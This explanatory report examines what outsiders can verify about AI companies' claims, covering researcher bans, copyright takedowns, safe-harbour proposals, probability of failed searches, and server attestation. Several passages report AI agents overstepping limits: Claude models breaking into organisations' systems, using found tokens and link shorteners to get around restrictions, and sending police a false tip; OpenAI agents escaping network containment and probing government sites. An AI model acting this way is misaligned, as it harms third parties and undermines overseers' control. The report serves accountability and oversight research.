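Around the end of 2023, the artist Reid Southen showed that short prompts could make Midjourney's image generator produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared, and again after Southen opened new accounts to continue testing. The findings were about copyright rather than hidden features, but the case shows how a company can stop further tests by the person best placed to run them.

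Lawsuits over research are rarer, but the possible cost is higher. X, the social network that offers Grok under its own separate terms, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023. X claimed the group had broken its ban on scraping by collecting posts for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. X later added to its terms a charge of $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day without permission. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, saying that X's terms "will stifle independent research".

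The terms can also make researchers liable for a company's legal costs. Anthropic's consumer terms make users who breach them responsible for the company's losses and lawyers' fees, to the extent the law permits. Google and OpenAI require this only of businesses and organisations, which could include a university or a civil-society group.

### Why companies restrict outside testing

Companies have good reason to fear copying, because others can train a model on their model's answers, which is known as distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI also argues in its usage policies that training on a model's outputs can transfer its abilities without its safeguards, so the copy may do things that the original refuses.

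Hidden reasoning is especially useful for this kind of training. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's reasoning. It also said it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. It did not want to train the reasoning to look acceptable, because the model might then learn to hide its real reasons. Showing users the raw reasoning would therefore have exposed them to any unacceptable text it contained.

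These are strong arguments against mass collection and publishing hidden reasoning. They are weaker against tests of model substitution, which typically need at most a few hundred requests, too few to copy a frontier model. A company could allow small audits and still investigate accounts that send millions of prompts.

Security is a better reason for some limits on adversarial prompts. A company that sees a user trying to get instructions for a weapon cannot tell from the prompt whether that person is a researcher, and if good intentions were a complete defence, any attacker could claim them. This reason does not extend to reading an app's code on one's own phone or recording its traffic, since neither tests the safeguards against such requests.

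Companies also have to protect other users' privacy. Facebook gave this reason in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University academics who ran the Ad Observatory, a project that collected political ads through a browser extension that volunteers installed. Facebook said the extension gathered information about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Facebook had reason to be careful after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app harvested the data of millions of users.

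The FTC replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Mozilla had also reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about the volunteers' friends. The people whose data was at issue were largely advertisers. The privacy argument is even weaker against someone who studies an app with test accounts and invented data.

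The evidence of chilling effects is also limited. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who fear suspension or legal action, and more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting their proposal. This is good evidence that the worry is common, but it doesn't show how many studies people abandoned because of it. Abandoned studies are hard to count because they leave no publication.

### Proctorio's disputes with its critics

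Proctorio sells software that watches students through their webcams during exams and flags behaviour as suspicious. Its disputes with two critics in 2020 show how a company can use copyright law against people who explain how such a system works.

Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, examined Proctorio's browser extension. Anyone who installed the extension received its code. In September 2020 Johnson criticised the software on Twitter and linked to short excerpts of the code as evidence. Proctorio sent Twitter takedown notices under the DMCA, and Twitter removed three of the posts.

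Under section 512 of the DMCA, a website avoids liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The person who posted the material can object with a counter-notice, and the website then normally restores it after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner goes to court. The copyright owner can get material removed quickly because no judge checks the claim first.

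Twitter restored Johnson's posts after the press asked about them, and said Proctorio's notices had been incomplete. EFF sued Proctorio on Johnson's behalf in April 2021, arguing that the excerpts were fair use and that the company had misused the takedown procedure. The two sides settled in 2022. Johnson's posts stayed up, but no court ruled on whether quoting a few lines of an app's code is fair use.

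In August 2020 Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia in Canada, tweeted links to training videos that Proctorio had put on YouTube. The videos were unlisted, so they did not appear in searches, but anyone with the link could watch them. Linkletter had not published any code, but Proctorio sued for copyright infringement and breach of confidence. It argued that the videos were meant for teachers and could help students cheat. Before hearing Linkletter's side, a court ordered Linkletter to stop sharing the videos.

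Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the case under a provincial law that protects public debate from lawsuits. A judge refused in March 2022, and an appeals court upheld the decision in April 2023. Both courts decided only that Proctorio's case was strong enough to continue, not whether Linkletter was liable. By the second ruling, Linkletter had spent more than two and a half years defending a few tweets, with the help of donations.

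Proctorio's concern about cheating was reasonable, because a student who knows exactly what triggers an alert can avoid it. People can evade many undisclosed AI systems, including age checks and safety routers, in the same way. But students also had a strong interest in knowing how the software judged them.

### Takedowns after the Claude Code leak

Anthropic had a more straightforward copyright claim in March 2026, when people copied the whole source code of Claude Code after the company published it by accident. A company keeps its copyright in code it publishes by mistake. Anthropic sent a takedown notice to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, which then blocked about 8,100 repositories.

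Many of the repositories GitHub took down after Anthropic's notice contained none of the leaked code. GitHub links a repository to its forks, the copies other users make of it. The repository named in the notice was in the same network as Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which holds material such as documentation and examples. Developers who had legitimately forked that public repository lost access to their copies.

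Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said this was unintentional. Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest, about 99% of the blocked repositories. Developers got their work back quickly because thousands complained at once and Anthropic agreed. A single researcher whose post is removed by mistake may have to file a counter-notice and wait.

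Reporters continued to describe KAIROS and undercover mode after the takedowns, since copyright covers a program's text and not the facts about what it does. At least one developer also used AI to rewrite the tool in another programming language.

Someone who finds an undisclosed feature can reduce the risk of a takedown by publishing as little of the code as possible. A description, the app's version number, the file's name and its checksum let anyone with the same version repeat the check. A few quoted lines can help readers who don't have that version. Johnson's case shows that even quoting a few lines may lead to a takedown notice, but a short excerpt is much easier to defend than 512,000 lines.

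### Promises not to sue

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Security researchers have had them for years. OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policy, published with its bug bounty in 2023, treats research that follows the policy as authorised. Researchers must report what they find and keep the details confidential until OpenAI allows them to publish. The bounty excluded problems with the content of a model's output, such as prompts that defeat its safeguards.

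Longpre and colleagues proposed two broader promises in 2024. The first, a legal safe harbour, would commit AI companies not to sue over good-faith research into the safety, security and trustworthiness of their systems if the researchers followed accepted rules for disclosure. The second, a technical safe harbour, would commit the companies not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. The second promise matters because a company can end a study by closing an account, without suing anyone.

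To stop attackers from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or non-profit groups decide who counts as a researcher, or offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Letting outside groups decide would prevent companies from choosing only friendly researchers, but it could exclude the hobbyists who made several of the discoveries described earlier, such as the developer who found Kimi's name in Cursor's traffic.

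In March 2025, many of the same researchers published a successor, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It recommends that AI companies accept reports of "flaws", a wider category than security vulnerabilities, and protect the people who report them. A flaw is roughly any condition that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The paper also proposes a standard report form and a central service to pass reports to every affected company, since the same prompt may work against several models.

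Some parts of these proposals are now in use. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, introduced a safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised, not to take legal action over it and to relax conflicting terms of service. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation controls. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems such as outsiders hijacking an AI agent.

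Most of these promises do not clearly cover someone who decompiles an app, finds a face-recognition system like NameTag and tells the public:

| Promise | Would it cover publishing a dormant feature? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bug bounty | No, unless the feature is also a security flaw, and then only after the company agrees to publication |
| 2024 proposal | Possibly, if the work counts as research into safety or trustworthiness |
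| 2025 proposal | Only if the feature violates a policy, such as a promise not to collect faceprints |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | It may cover testing the model, but publication depends on the organisation's rules |

Security researchers wait to publish a vulnerability because publishing too early helps criminals use it. An undisclosed feature may be working as the company intended, in which case there is nothing to repair and this reason for secrecy does not apply. If a researcher had reported NameTag to Meta privately and waited for permission to publish, Meta could have removed the code first, and the public might never have learned how far the work had gone.

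Grok Build's uploads exposed passwords, so a bug bounty could reasonably have covered them, and a short delay before publication might have protected users if SpaceXSI had turned the uploads off at once. By contrast, a researcher studying ChatGPT's safety router could report that OpenAI was switching models and leave out how to avoid the switch.

A promise that covered such findings would have to protect people who check whether a company's public statements are true, even when they find no flaw. It would need to let researchers do static analysis, record their own traffic, make a limited number of API requests and publish without the company's approval. It could still require them to keep other people's data private and to delay publishing details that would help an attacker. For phone apps, the company would have to waive its claims under both section 1201 and its terms of service, because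 permission to break the contract does not necessarily include permission to decrypt the code. Even then, the promise would bind only the company that made it. If the app contained encrypted code from other suppliers, each of them could still object.

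## Which frontier deployment claims outsiders can test

Even with a company's full permission to study its app, a researcher can test a claim only if what it describes leaves a trace outside the company. Researchers can usually test claims about code on users' phones or data leaving their computers, but a model that only employees use may leave no outside trace. The table lists eight claims by frontier developers, starting with those that outsiders can test most easily.

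| Claim | What outsiders could observe, and how | Could this refute the claim? | Could it confirm the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build respected users' choice to disable data upload (SpaceXAI, July 2026) | Uploads, with an intercepting proxy | Yes | Only for the version and setting tested |
| Face recognition for smart glasses: "nothing has shipped to consumers" (Meta, June 2026) | Code and models, by static analysis, and whether they run, by dynamic analysis | Yes | Only weakly, because the company can turn features on for some users |
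| ChatGPT names the active model if a user asks (OpenAI, September 2025) | The model's answer and the label in the browser's technical data | Yes, if they differ | No, because OpenAI controls both |
| ChatGPT sends sensitive conversations to reasoning models (OpenAI, September 2025) | Labels on the replies to many different prompts | Yes, and it could show that the disclosure was incomplete | Only for the prompts tested |
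| Stricter safeguards are active for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Refusals and blocked replies, by sending prompts | Only weakly | In part for misuse, and not at all for theft of the model |
| Mythos is too powerful to release widely (Anthropic, April 2026) | Model names in public apps, APIs and resellers' lists | Yes, if people outside the selected group can use it | No |
| The model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts is unreleased (OpenAI, October 2026) | The manuscripts, and the output of public models | Hardly | No |
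| Training of the most capable models stopped from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, November 2026) | Almost nothing | Only with a leak or stray traffic | No |

### Claims about products

Researchers tested the claims about Grok Build and Meta's glasses on devices they owned, but neither test settled the dispute because each company's statement was ambiguous. A statement that specified the setting, version and date would be easier to refute. It would also deserve more trust if researchers tried to refute it and failed.

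Outsiders can check the name of a model in ChatGPT only against other information from OpenAI. If the name in the model's reply differs from the name in the technical data, at least one is wrong, but both could be wrong even if they match. Anthropic notes in its published instructions for Claude that people can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that name a different model may be accurate. Statistical tests are little help, since outsiders have no trusted copy of ChatGPT's models to compare against.

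One clear exception, such as the "gpt-5-chat-safety" label, is enough to show that a company's description of its routing is incomplete. Confirming the description is much harder, because a researcher would have to try every kind of message that might trigger a switch between models, on every type of account.

### Safeguards and restricted access

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. According to the announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Claude 4 You*, one part makes it harder to steal the model's weights, and the other limits the risk that people misuse Claude to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

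An outsider with an ordinary account can test some of the protection against misuse by sending harmless questions on topics close to the restricted ones and recording which questions the service blocks. Anthropic said the measures should cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics, so many blocked replies on other subjects would count against that description.

Outsiders have a harder time showing whether a safeguard is on. Claude may refuse a question because of its training, even if a separate filter has stopped working. A harmful answer does not show that the safeguards were off either, because Anthropic promised only to limit the risk. A sudden change, such as a service blocking 95 of 100 test questions one month and only 10 of the same questions the next, would be better evidence and would warrant an explanation from the company.

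Outsiders cannot test how well a developer protects its model weights. If thieves published the weights, everyone would know the protection had failed. Several years without a theft could mean that the security was good or that nobody capable had tried.

A company may also run the same model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. Evaluators often need safeguards turned off to measure what a model can do. A researcher with an ordinary account can therefore learn only which safeguards apply to ordinary accounts.

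Some commitments depend on a judgement that no test could check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company does not deploy models with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them. If an outsider found a weakness in the safeguards and argued that the risk was still too high, OpenAI could reply that it had known about the weakness and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

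Claims about restricted access are easier to refute, at least in principle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said it was too powerful to release widely in a secure way. If the public could buy access from a reseller, Mythos would not be restricted in practice, but buyers would have to prove which model they had reached. A reseller can call any model "Mythos", and people without authorised access have no genuine replies for comparison. Anyone who did have unauthorised access would also have a good reason to keep quiet, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that the restriction works.

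### Why one finding outweighs a failed search

A company that denies having a feature makes a claim about every version of its app, every account and every country, so one good counterexample refutes it. A search that finds nothing has covered only some of the places where the feature could be, so its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to find the feature if it existed.

Suppose that a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that an app contains a certain undisclosed feature. Suppose also that the search never reports a feature that is absent. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the feature exists is:

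P(feature | nothing found) = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Here p is the chance before the search and d is the share of such features that the search detects. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 apps, of which 200 have the feature:

- **A search that detects 90%** finds the feature in 180 apps and misses it in 20. It also finds nothing in the 800 apps without the feature. Of the 820 apps where it finds nothing, 20 have the feature, or about 2.4%.
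- **A search that detects 30%** finds the feature in 60 apps and misses it in 140. Of the 940 apps where it finds nothing, 140 have the feature, or about 15%.

A researcher could write "We found no evidence of the feature" after either a strong or a weak search, but only the strong search gives good grounds for thinking that the feature is absent. The weak one hardly changes the researcher's opinion.

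Researchers rarely know their detection rate, and feature flags can lower it greatly. If a company turns a feature on for a random 5% of accounts and a researcher watches ten accounts, the chance that at least one has the feature is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The researcher would need 45 accounts to reach 90%. If the feature is on only in a country where the researcher has no account, adding accounts elsewhere won't help.

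Several failed searches are more convincing than one if they use different methods. Seven independent searches that each detect 30% of features would together detect about 92%. But if seven teams run the same keyword search on the same app version, the last six will add almost nothing because they will miss the same features as the first.

A positive finding can be strong evidence even when the search misses most apps that have the feature, as long as false alarms are rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 apps have the feature, and the search detects it in 30% of those and wrongly reports it in 1% of the rest. The search would produce 60 correct findings and 8 false ones, so a finding would raise the chance that an app has the feature from 20% to 88%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be 40 false findings, and the chance would rise only to 60%.

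A search that misses records can mislead even the company that holds them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the automated search for relevant transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing files for METR, which evaluates AI models.

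Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the search worked, but four cases give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

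### What the websites saw and what the logs added

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published another report on Claude's behaviour on real websites, this time about less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

- Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
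- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

The clearest example of the difference between outside and inside evidence involves a Philadelphia police web form about unsolved murders. Claude claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

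| Question | What the police had | What Anthropic could establish |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tip contain? | A short message, dated 18 July at 11:27 p.m. | The same message |
| Who sent it? | No name or contact details | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Why? | Nothing beyond the message | An automated test had told the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages |
| Did it break the model's instructions? | No access to the instructions | They banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but did not rule out forms |

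The tip was flagged as spam, and the police did not investigate it. Without Anthropic's logs, they had little reason to suspect an AI company, let alone a particular model. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. It told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

Experts might also interpret the same logs differently. Anthropic concluded that Claude had probably been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but said its view might change. Outsiders could not form their own view, because they had only the passages that Anthropic chose to quote.

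Other receiving sites may have had even less reason to notice anything. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. Requests with valid tokens would probably look much like those from the map itself. Neither Anthropic nor the affected companies knew about the more serious break-ins until July, when Anthropic reported them, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The earliest of those three incidents dated from April.

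Anthropic did not name the organisations in the October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names nobody else can look for the same traces. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Each organisation it notified can check that for its own systems, and the Philadelphia police said they saw no sign of a breach, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it for all the cases together.

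Website operators also cannot tell how often a model behaves this way, because they do not know how many times it ran without causing trouble. AISI ran the tests itself, so it could measure the rate, and found that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Operators of the sites that Mythos 5 reached would have seen only some of those nine runs.

### Models used only inside the company

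Many people learn of an internal model only when its developer publishes something the model produced. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a collection of mathematics papers by an unreleased OpenAI model. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

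A checked proof is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, and therefore of what OpenAI's systems can do. Outsiders can't learn from it how many employees use the model, what else they use it for, or what safeguards apply. They could compare the papers with the output of OpenAI's public models, but similar output would not show that the public was using the same model, and differences in style or ability could come from different instructions or more computing time.

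The same problem applies to decisions about internal use. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI said it had paused internal deployment of a new model after incidents in which a series of acceptable-looking steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. Customers did not have the model, so they would have seen no difference whether OpenAI paused it or kept using it.

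Internal models sometimes leave traces, usually because something has gone wrong. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines public records from a web security service that AI agents had used to get around limits on their internet access. It links at least some of the activity to agents previously attributed to OpenAI. The records go back to at least 6 March, two months before the incidents already publicly known. Outsiders therefore corrected the timeline without access to a company's logs.

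A week later the group, led by the AI oversight lab Transluce, published a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026). A Portuguese web archive had recorded more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. More than 10,000 contained a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used settings that matched one question in a public benchmark that tests models on finding obscure facts online. The researchers inferred that the agents' task was to find school statistics and that nobody had asked them to hack anything.

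The three-letter tag points to OpenAI, but anyone could have added it. The agents' methods and timing strengthen the case because they also fit activity with other links to the company. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites, but had not confirmed Transluce's finding that agents also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site.

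In other cases, the evidence was too weak to name the operator. Canada's national archive received similar requests, but the researchers did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. An October entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes agents searching old newspapers and lists the model and operator as unknown.

Public records are also poor evidence that nothing worse happened. The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining the same wave of activity. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. Using only public information, they could not rule out that sensitive data had been accessed.

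Outsiders will probably find fewer of these traces in future. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company now trains its frontier models in offline environments. This should protect other people's websites, but it also removes the accidental evidence that let outsiders study the company's internal agents. A public archive will contain nothing if the containment works, but it may also contain nothing for a long time if OpenAI's description of the containment is wrong.

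### Pauses in training

OpenAI announced two pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first was partial. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. Fortune (2026) accurately described this as a pause in "some aspects of AI training".

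The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training environment got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But OpenAI announced it on 25 September, and Condon's report places the decision on that day, hours after the company had disclosed its agents' behaviour on government websites. The company may have stopped some work immediately and widened the pause later. Outsiders could not tell, and for the first five days they did not know there was a pause.

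北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, says that OpenAI's pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the latest models with tools, but left ChatGPT and the public API unaffected. Customers would not have noticed the pause, and an app teardown, a proxy and a fingerprinting test would each have given the same result on 19 September as on 26 September.

Outsiders could look for indirect signs that a company has stopped a large training run, which should leave it with spare processors. On 11 September, OpenAI was short of them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for its Astra model. If OpenAI had reopened the plan in late September, that might have suggested that training had stopped, but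 new hardware or a fall in demand could also have explained it.

Electricity use is hardly a better check, because processors that had been training one model could run safety tests, train smaller models or serve customers and use about as much power as before. OpenAI says it did some of these things during the August pause. Even a meter on the data centre would not show an outsider which model the processors were being used for.

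Refuting such a claim would take luck. An employee might leak records, a later technical report might date a training run to the last week of September, or agents might leave traffic on a public website that someone could tie to a paused model. If none of this happened, the claim would be only slightly more credible than on the day OpenAI made it. The pause may well have happened as described, and OpenAI had a plausible reason for it, but people who believe the claim are relying on the company's word.

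Outsiders also cannot test how well OpenAI's emergency controls work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, says OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could quickly check this by timing a stop, but would need OpenAI to grant access.

### The case for testing from outside

The best argument for these methods is that outsiders can use them without the company's permission. A company can choose the model, the dates and the terms of publication when it invites an evaluator, but it has no such control over a researcher who already has the app.

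The tests are also cheap, many costing about $30 or less. At that price, several people can repeat a test within days, which matters more than the first tester's reputation.

Companies have also changed their products soon after such findings, as Meta did with NameTag and SpaceXAI with Grok Build. Even a low chance of detection may discourage false denials, because a company can't know which version of its product someone has kept or who will examine it next year.

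### The case against relying on it

Outsiders can test least where the stakes for AI safety are highest. A teardown could expose a hidden face-recognition model, but not a dangerous model that only employees use, poorly protected model weights or a training run that continued during a supposed pause. If journalists and regulators judged a company by the claims that outsiders can test, it could earn a good reputation with honest apps and still mislead the public about the claims they can't test.

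Results also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a model, a safeguard or a feature flag on its servers right after a test. A report that leaves out the account, country and version tested can make a narrow result sound like a general one.

Companies can also learn to reveal less, as Cursor did when it blocked interception of Composer 2's traffic. Several of the best-known discoveries depended on carelessness that is easy to correct. An app maker could remove dormant code before each release, give its models meaningless names, and download a feature's code only when it turns the feature on.

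Moving a feature to a server can create different evidence, however. If Meta moved its face-recognition models from the app to its own servers, the glasses or the phone would have to send it images or faceprints. A researcher with a proxy might notice this traffic, and it would contradict any promise to keep the data on the phone. The method would fail if the app already sent images to Meta for another purpose, because Meta could then run face recognition on them without any change visible to users.

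## Access that would make the remaining claims checkable

Outsiders can check a claim about a company's servers only if they get evidence from inside. Some companies now provide it through attestation, in which a server's hardware produces a cryptographic statement of which software it is running. Where attestation can't help, the evidence has to come from people with inside access, such as regulators, auditors and employees.

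### How a phone checks a server

The best-documented example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's 2024 technical overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, starts from the problem that outsiders generally can't verify a cloud service's promise not to log users' data. Even if the promise is true now, a later software update could break it without outsiders noticing.

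Attestation depends on hashes, which are checksums that change if even one character of a file does. PCC uses them like this:

1. Apple enters the hashes of each new software release in a public log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware hashes the code before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while it is running.
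3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurements and an encryption key that belongs to that server.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the measurements in the public log.
5. If they match a logged release, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. Researchers download the logged software, confirm that it has the same hashes, and examine it.

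The key in the third step prevents Apple from showing the phone a statement from a trustworthy server and then reading the request on a different one.

The log must also make it impossible for Apple to rewrite history unnoticed. Logs of this kind usually arrange their hashes in a tree. With four releases, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the top of the tree is:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Here H means hashing two values together. If Apple later swapped the second release for another, h₂ would change, and so would the root. Anyone who had saved the old root would notice. With the tree, the phone needs only h₁, H(h₃, h₄) and the root to confirm that the second release is in the log. For a log of 1,024 releases, it would need ten hashes and the root.

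Attestation proves which software a server is running, but not what that software does. If Apple logged a release that secretly kept a copy of every request, phones would accept it. Someone would have to reverse engineer the release to discover the copying, as researchers do with apps. Apple publishes the executable programs for every release but the source code for only some components. Unlike with ordinary reverse engineering of server software, researchers know they are examining the same programs that handle users' requests.

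Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a harmful release could run for that long before outsiders could read it. The log entry would remain as evidence, which makes the system better at deterring abuse than at preventing it. Researchers also need to inspect the code on the phone that performs the check, since an update could weaken it.

### What outsiders have learned about PCC

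Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes a virtual research environment that runs PCC's software on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can start any release, alter it, debug it and send it requests. Apple's maximum reward ranges from $50,000 to $1 million, depending on the kind of flaw.

At least one researcher has used this access successfully. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a $150,000 award for a flaw that could have compromised PCC's privacy guarantees. The flaw was in Apple's own approved software, so attestation could not have revealed it to users, and someone had to look for it.

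The research environment uses demonstration models, so researchers can use it to study how PCC handles data but not how Apple's production models behave. Apple also commissions regular independent examinations of how it sets up and protects PCC's servers, but the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services that run on them.

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) examined what this evidence can establish by rating four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft from 0 to 3 in five areas, such as how long a system keeps data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) scored 2 for data retention and 1 for limiting the data it receives. The documents did not establish whether users get proper notice when a request goes to the cloud.

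Chung and Badhe mainly argue that each piece of evidence supports only one kind of claim. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that an assistant used only the data it needed for a task. If a phone sends PCC a user's whole inbox to answer a question about one email, PCC can protect that data perfectly and still have received far too much. They also note that PCC's newer agent features keep encrypted data between steps of a task, although the servers can't read it without keys from the user's device. Apple's 2024 description of PCC as keeping nothing after it replies therefore no longer covers every use.

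Both authors work at Google, which competes with Apple and Microsoft. They relied on public documents and tested none of the systems. They did not score Google's Android AI service above PCC in any area, but they left out Private AI Compute, Google's closest equivalent to PCC.

PCC is also becoming harder to check because Apple no longer runs all of it in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google's servers with NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of the Google hardware it uses. For components that could leak data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two independent suppliers, so compromising one supplier should not be enough to defeat the attestation. According to Google Cloud, the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect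 it.

Apple said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer and promised research tools for the new servers. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes a systems architect who asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. If the design works, Google would have no readable data to hand over. But a government could instead demand a change to the system, in which case the public log would matter most.

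### WhatsApp and Google

WhatsApp's Private Processing addresses a similar problem. End-to-end encryption stops Meta from reading users' messages, so an AI model on Meta's servers can't summarise them either. In April 2025 Meta described a design in which the phone compares the server's measurements with a ledger held by a third party before sending messages to the server's secure hardware. Meta would need that third party's help to hide an unapproved program from users.

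Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, gave outsiders less to check. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google publishes hashes of its server programs. It lists outside inspection of the attestation itself as a future step.

| System | What the company publishes | What researchers can run | Independent review | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Hashes and programs for every release, and some source code | Releases on their own Mac, with demonstration models | Server setup and protection only | How production models behave |
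| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Meta promised hashes, software images and some source code | The images, once Meta releases them | NCC Group's *Reports* lists a 2025 review of message summaries | Features added after the review |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Hashes of server programs | No public equivalent of Apple's environment at launch | 100 person-days by NCC Group | Whether Google could secretly approve other software |

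Google's system has a gap because Google, rather than the user's phone, checks the servers' attestation. In PCC, the phone compares the measurements with a public log. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Google's system the phone trusts a key, and an internal Google service called Borg Prime checks the servers' attestation and decides which of them may use that key. Google as an organisation could make Borg Prime approve an altered server that sent users' data elsewhere.

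Anderson and colleagues, of the security company NCC Group, consider it unavoidable that Google has this power, because it also designs the chips that process the data. They are right that a chip's maker could always build in a hidden way to extract data. But altering a chip is much harder than approving a different program, and a public check would make approving one much riskier for Google. Google similarly says that its plan to let experts inspect the attestation would reduce the threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system".

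Their review is still good evidence that the system protects users from a single dishonest employee. Ten consultants worked on it, and the main problems they reported had low risk ratings. One was that an attacker might identify a user from the timing of requests. Google replied that this would be difficult because so many people use the system at once.

The review also shows how much even invited experts have to take on trust. The consultants could not directly test whether a crashed program would save users' data. Google instead shared a screen, made the programs crash and showed that they saved no copy of their memory. The consultants also could not confirm that user data entered only the three programs Google had named.

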